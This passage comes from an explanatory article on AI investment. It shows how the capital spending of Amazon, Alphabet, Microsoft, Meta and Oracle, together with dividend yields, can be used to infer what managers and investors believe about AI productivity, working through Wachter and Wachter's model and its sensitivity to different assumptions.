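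In Chen's model, the price of AI shares relative to other shares depends heavily on how profits are divided. Chen assumes, rather than estimates, that a singularity gives AI shares a fifth of the other companies' portion of dividends. If they gained a tenth instead, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would make their price 1.5 times as high as that of other shares, relative to dividends, rather than twice as high. If they gained nothing, because private companies or customers took it all, both kinds of share would trade at the same multiple of dividends however likely investors thought AGI was.

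## The capital spending of five technology firms

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will spend about $800 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, five times as much as in 2022. This spending depends partly on how much demand their managers, who know AI well, expect, because a firm that builds a data centre loses money if the customers never come. It also depends on what a dollar would be worth to shareholders if AGI arrived, because managers who maximise their firm's market value weigh outcomes by state prices, just as buyers of its shares do.

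### Building until the last dollar is worth a dollar

Suppose investors see a 30% chance of AGI, as in the earlier contract example. A firm can spend $1 on computing capacity that will be worth $3 next year if AGI arrives and $0.50 if it does not. On average, the capacity will be worth 0.30 × $3 + 0.70 × $0.50 = $1.25.

If AGI would double the investors' consumption, the state price of a dollar with AGI is 7.5 cents and the state price of a dollar without it is 70 cents, ignoring impatience. The capacity is then worth 3 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 57.5 cents to shareholders, so building it would lower the firm's market value. If AGI would halve their consumption, the state price of a dollar with AGI is $1.20, and the same capacity is worth $3.95. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the firm should build only if AGI would halve investors' consumption.

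The managers' own probability does not matter here unless they have private information. If they thought AGI was 60% likely, they would expect the capacity to be worth $2, but in the first case the market would still value it at 57.5 cents. Managers who have seen an unreleased model, however, may know that AGI is closer than investors think and expect the share price to rise once investors find out. Their capital spending could then contain information about AI that share prices do not yet reflect.

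As a firm builds more, each extra data centre earns less, because the most valuable uses come first. The firm should stop when the last dollar it spends adds exactly one dollar to its market value:

1 = the sum, over all outcomes, of state price × (extra earnings + remaining value of the capital).

The core rule of q theory is that a firm should build when q, the market value of its capital divided by the cost of replacing it, is above one. Building quickly costs more than building slowly, so the theory predicts that firms close the gap between q and one over several years.

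Cochrane's production-based asset pricing uses the rule in reverse. An economist who observes a firm's investment and knows its technology can calculate the return on that investment, which should equal the return on the firm's shares. But the rule gives only one equation for each kind of capital, no matter how many outcomes are possible. Options with many strikes give a state price for each level of the index, so capital spending reveals much less about individual outcomes than options do.

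### Discount rates in practice

Few managers use state prices. Most forecast a project's average payoff and discount it at a required return, often called a hurdle rate, which takes the place of the state prices. In the example, a required return of 117% would reduce $1.25 to 57.5 cents, and one of −68% would raise it to $3.95. Real projects are much less extreme, but the required return can still determine whether the same forecast justifies building.

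In theory, the return a firm requires on its investments should equal its cost of capital, the return that investors demand. The economists Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber tested this using the required returns, or discount rates, that managers mentioned on calls with investors. These rates moved much less than one for one with the cost of capital, and the gap widened over the decades as the cost of capital fell. A firm's spending may therefore respond only weakly when investors change their view of a risk.

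Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, make the most detailed attempt to infer beliefs from AI spending. They assume that AI capital has to return 15% a year after inflation, the baseline in a report by the fund manager Vanguard, which gives a range of 10% to 25%.

Control by a founder further weakens the link between spending and market prices, because the firm's spending is then better evidence of the founder's beliefs than of the market's. According to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares to raise cash while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control. Shareholders who dislike a founder's plans can sell, but they cannot stop the spending. The founder can act on their own probability of AGI, and may want to build it first for reasons other than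 profit. Another billion dollars also barely changes what a billionaire consumes, so a founder may care less about risk than other shareholders do.

### Spending since 2022

Wachter and Wachter took their figures from company filings and earnings calls up to the spring of 2026. The firms have since raised their planned spending. The table gives spending in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, autumn guidance | 2027, estimate |
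|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 70 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |

The autumn figures for the four largest firms come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which puts their total at $720 billion to $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a figure above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figure of about $71 billion is an estimate. It is the average of Oracle's target of about $50 billion for the year to May 2026 and its guidance of $90 billion to $95 billion for the following year, reported in *Oracle Q1 Results*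 (Holloway, 2026).

No firm has published a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that column from signed leases, chip supply agreements and customer contracts. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest firms are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars that year, which is close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

The spending has used up most of the firms' spare cash. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion for the four firms together, and it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that after the latest results, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% and Amazon's by about 7%, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%. These moves are poor evidence of whether shareholders approve of the spending, because Alphabet and Amazon also missed analysts'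 forecasts for revenue and earnings.

Executives publicly justify the spending by pointing to customer demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive forecast that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted executives' mentions of superintelligence on earnings calls and found none for Amazon or Alphabet.

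### From spending to a 2.7-fold jump

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector depends on its productivity z and its capital K:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3).

The rule for building then becomes

⅓ × (z / K)^(2/3) = required return + depreciation.

The left-hand side is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of capital. Depreciation is the share of the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, set at 25%, which corresponds to a four-year life. With a required return of 15%, the last dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year, 25 cents to cover depreciation and 15 cents for investors.

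If a breakthrough makes the AI sector more productive, the last dollar of capital earns more than 40 cents, so firms build until it earns 40 cents again. Those earnings depend only on the ratio of z to K, so capital has to rise by the same factor as productivity. An economist who knows how much capital firms want can therefore infer how much more productive they think AI has become. The required return cancels out of this calculation if it is the same before and after the breakthrough.

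The calculation has three steps. First, spending of $155 billion in 2022 just replaced worn-out capital, so the capital stock was 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. Second, if productivity is multiplied by J, firms in the model spend enough in the first year to replace worn-out capital and multiply the stock by J, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. In total they spend

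620 × (0.25 + J − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × J).

Third, actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives J = 2.69.

Wachter and Wachter conclude that, to justify their plans, managers must believe the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. After such a jump, firms would at first produce 1.93 times as much with their existing capital, and output would reach 2.69 times its earlier level only once the capital stock had caught up. This delay may be one reason the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

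The model does not fit the timing of the spending well. In the model, firms would have spent $1.2 trillion in 2024 and about $417 billion in each of the next three years. Actual spending started low and accelerated. Standard theories in which building quickly is expensive also predict that spending slows after a single breakthrough. Wachter and Wachter mention the time needed to manufacture chips and connect power supplies as important constraints, and leave the problem to later research. Another possible explanation is that firms became more optimistic each year rather than all at once.

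### How firm is the 2.7?

The table shows how the required jump changes with the assumptions. Wachter and Wachter calculated the figure for slower depreciation. The other figures are not in their paper and come from putting different inputs into their equations.

| Assumption | Productivity jump needed |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's baseline | 2.7 |
| 2026 spending is $800 billion, as in the autumn guidance | 2.7 |
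| 2026 spending is $800 billion and 2027 spending is no higher | 2.5 |
| Higher prices account for a tenth of spending in 2026 and 2027 | 2.5 |
| AI capital depreciates by 15% a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| The required return falls from 15% to 10% after the jump | 2.2 |
| The required return rises from 15% to 20% after the jump | 3.2 |
| Firms already expect an even chance of a second, equal jump | 1.9 |
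| Capital builds up year by year at the actual pace | 3.5 |

Some of these alternatives are plausible. When Meta raised its guidance in April 2026, it attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices, which add to spending without adding capacity. The evidence on depreciation is mixed. Microsoft and Alphabet now assume that servers last six years, but Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on Oracle's September call with analysts, customers renewed or took over every expiring contract for Oracle's AI chips at prices 20% above the original, although most of the chips were at least four years old. If that continued, a four-year life would be too short.

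Firms want more capital when investors require a lower return, even if AI is no more productive. If the required return falls from 15% to 10%, the last dollar invested has to earn 35 cents a year instead of 40. Desired capital then rises by a factor of (0.40 / 0.35)^(3/2) = 1.22, which leaves a factor of 2.69 / 1.22 = 2.2 for the productivity jump to explain. Such a fall could happen if investors held AI capital as a hedge against AGI, as in Chen's model. But a lower required return cannot plausibly explain all of the spending, because without any gain in productivity it would have to fall to about −4%.

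### A certain jump or a small chance of a larger one

Wachter and Wachter interpret the spending as a response to a jump that has already happened. Firms might instead be building for a jump that may never come. If there is a chance p that productivity will be multiplied by J next year, their equations multiply the amount of capital that firms want today by

[(1 − p) + p × J^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Many combinations of p and J multiply desired capital by 2.69.

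| Size of the possible jump | Chance that justifies the same capital |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 100% |
| 7.2-fold (two jumps of 2.7) | 34% |
| 19.5-fold (three jumps) | 15% |
| 100-fold | 4.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.9% |

A firm that is sure AI is already 2.7 times as productive would build about as many data centres as a firm that sees a 1% chance of something close to a new industrial revolution, even though their forecasts of AGI would be very different.

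These chances also assume that a dollar is worth the same to shareholders whether or not the jump happens. If it is not, p is a risk-neutral probability, and the required return should exclude compensation for the risk of the jump. With a risk aversion of 2, a risk-neutral probability of 34% means shareholders believe the jump has a 67% chance if it would double their consumption, and an 11% chance if it would halve it.

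### The growth scenarios

Wachter and Wachter allow for further jumps of the same size after 2027. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and an independent 50% chance of one in 2030. They also assume that firms learn of each chance a year ahead. This gives three scenarios for how much AI will add to GDP by 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
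|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The AI sector produced about 3.1% of output before the boom, and the additions to GDP follow almost directly from that share. One jump multiplies the sector's output by 2.7, which adds 3.1 × 1.7 = 5.3% to GDP. After three jumps, the sector is 19.5 times its original size and adds 3.1 × 18.5 = 57%. The rest of the economy gains nothing in the model, although cheaper AI would probably help other industries too.

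Only the moderate scenario depends on what firms have spent or plan to spend. Even its productivity gain would be large compared with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Jessica Wachter, on a conference call transcribed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), compared the scenario's annual gain to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s.

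The 50% chance is an assumption. Wachter said on the call that "nobody knows" whether more jumps will come, and that a coin flip is the best way to model this because 50% is the most uncertain probability. The paper cites Metaculus forecasts and a survey of AI researchers only to show how widely opinions differ. The assumption still has large consequences when the outcome is worth a fifth or more of GDP.

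Weighted by their probabilities, the three scenarios add an average of about 26% to GDP. The interviewer on the call suggested using a 30% chance of another jump each year instead, which would reduce the average to 16%. A 10% chance would reduce it to 8.5%. Spending up to 2027 would be the same in each case because the model's firms do not anticipate further jumps until 2028, an assumption that Wachter and Wachter admit is unrealistic. In the model, an even chance of another jump raises desired capital by 78% as soon as firms learn of it. If they already believe in that chance, part of today's spending is a response to it, and the jump that has already happened need only be 1.9-fold. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* recommends treating the moderate scenario as the most relevant for decisions and the other two as tail scenarios.

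The "singularity" is also milder than some forecasts of AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and much faster than people. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output after the first jump. Reaching it would take about three more jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. Firms need not expect anything like Amodei's forecast for their present spending to make sense.

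### The 4% chance and the dividend yield

The even chance cannot last indefinitely, because the AI sector's value would be infinite if its expected growth exceeded the required return forever. With jumps by a factor of 2.7 and a required return of 15%, the yearly chance must stay below 0.15 / 1.69 = 8.9%. For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use a lower figure of 4%, which they derive from the stock market instead of capital spending.

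They start from the standard formula for a share whose dividends grow at a steady rate:

dividend yield = required return − growth of dividends.

In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 94 times its dividends, a yield of 1.06%, and the 30-year inflation-protected bond yielded 2.7%. Adding an equity premium of 5% to the bond yield gives a required return of 7.7%. The dividend yield provides 1.06 percentage points of that, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 6.6% a year, which Wachter and Wachter round to 7%. If all of that growth comes from 2.7-fold jumps, each adding 169%, the yearly chance of a jump is 6.6 / 169, or about 4%.

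The equity premium is an input to this calculation. The dividend yield gives only the difference between the required return and growth, so an analyst who assumes a higher premium must infer faster growth and more frequent jumps. The table repeats the calculation with other premiums.

| Equity premium | Implied dividend growth | Yearly chance of a jump | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
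| 0% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 43% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 55% |
| 8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 69% |

The 0% row gives the risk-neutral probability, since an investor indifferent to risk would accept the return on a safe bond. Market prices determine that row, but the other rows also require an estimate of the premium, which remains uncertain by a factor of about three even with decades of option prices.

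If ordinary growth accounts for two percentage points of the increase in dividends, the 5% premium implies a 2.7% chance instead of 3.9%. Companies also return cash by buying back shares. If dividends and buybacks together yielded 2.5%, for example, the chance would be 3.1%.

More seriously, the calculation equates the growth of dividends across the whole S&P 500 with the growth of the AI sector. In the moderate scenario that sector produces 8% of output, so jumps that have a 4% chance of occurring each year would at first add only about half a percentage point a year to GDP growth. Wachter and Wachter's long-run growth rate of about 7% applies to the economy only once AI accounts for nearly all output.

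### Why a boom raises the equity premium

The required return and the chance of a boom also affect each other. Investors who expect a boom to make them richer want a higher return on shares. Wachter and Wachter calculate the size of this effect for a representative investor, with a 4% yearly chance of a jump. The table shows their results for a risk aversion of 3.

| | Rise in consumption at each jump | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
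|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 5% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Transformative | 13% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Singularity | 29% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| AI is the whole economy | 93% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Their main result is that the equity premium rises by about 3 percentage points from the first row to the last. While AI is a smaller part of the economy, the premium rises by no more than 0.6 points.

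The 3 points come from the gap between real-world and risk-neutral probabilities. When consumption rises by 93%, a dollar is worth 1.93⁻³ = 0.14 times as much as without the jump, so a real-world chance of 4% becomes a risk-neutral chance of about 0.6%. Investors expect jumps to add 0.04 × 93 = 3.7% a year to their wealth but pay only for the 0.5% that the risk-neutral chance implies, which leaves a premium of 3.2%.

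The paper's 4% chance assumes an equity premium of 5%, but its model produces premiums between 0.4% and 3.5%. If the boom added 3 points to a premium of 5%, the dividend yield would imply a yearly chance of 5.7%. If it also raised the required return on AI capital from 15% to 18%, the productivity jump needed to justify current spending would be 3.0 instead of 2.7. In Chen's model, by contrast, the household becomes poorer when AI takes off, so it accepts a lower return on AI shares. The direction of the correction depends on whether investors expect to gain or lose from AI, which cannot be inferred from the spending or the dividend yield.

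### Managers can be wrong

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would describe only what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If AI turned out to be less useful than managers expect, customers would not pay for the capacity, and some firms could go bankrupt. On the conference call, Jessica Wachter confirmed that rational investment is an assumption and defended it by arguing that the largest American companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years. The interviewer disagreed, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse.

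Rivalry may also inflate the total, because firms that each expect to win a winner-take-all market will together build more than the market can support. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each firm expected to be the sole survivor. The jump needed is then 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which started from only $5 billion. Meta's figure is lower than Alphabet's and Microsoft's, so these results provide no evidence that its founder's control has led it to spend unusually heavily.

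Limits on borrowing have the opposite effect, since a firm may want more capital than it can finance. Oracle, for example, had $125 billion of debt by the end of August 2026 and a lower credit rating than its larger rivals, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Shortages have a similar effect. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late.

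Other omissions make the 2.7 too low. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter note that the five-firm total for 2026 leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, whose spending would raise it from $755 billion to $843 billion. They also calculate that the jump would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if firms did most of their catching up towards 2027, as the data suggest. Market power would also make the estimate too low, because a firm that holds back capacity to keep prices high invests less than its productivity would justify. The model rules this out by assuming that competition removes all excess profit.

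Railways show that overbuilding and a real boom can coincide. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Companies eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, mostly decades later, when cars and motorways took the traffic. Technology firms have much less time to profit from AI hardware, since the chips bought in 2026 may be obsolete by 2030.

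Wachter said on the call that the spending will be justified if the firms' productivity rises 2.7-fold by 2030, and that their earnings should rise by roughly the same factor. Anyone can check this forecast against company accounts, but that would not establish whether managers had been sure of a 2.7-fold rise or had gambled on a small chance of a much larger one.
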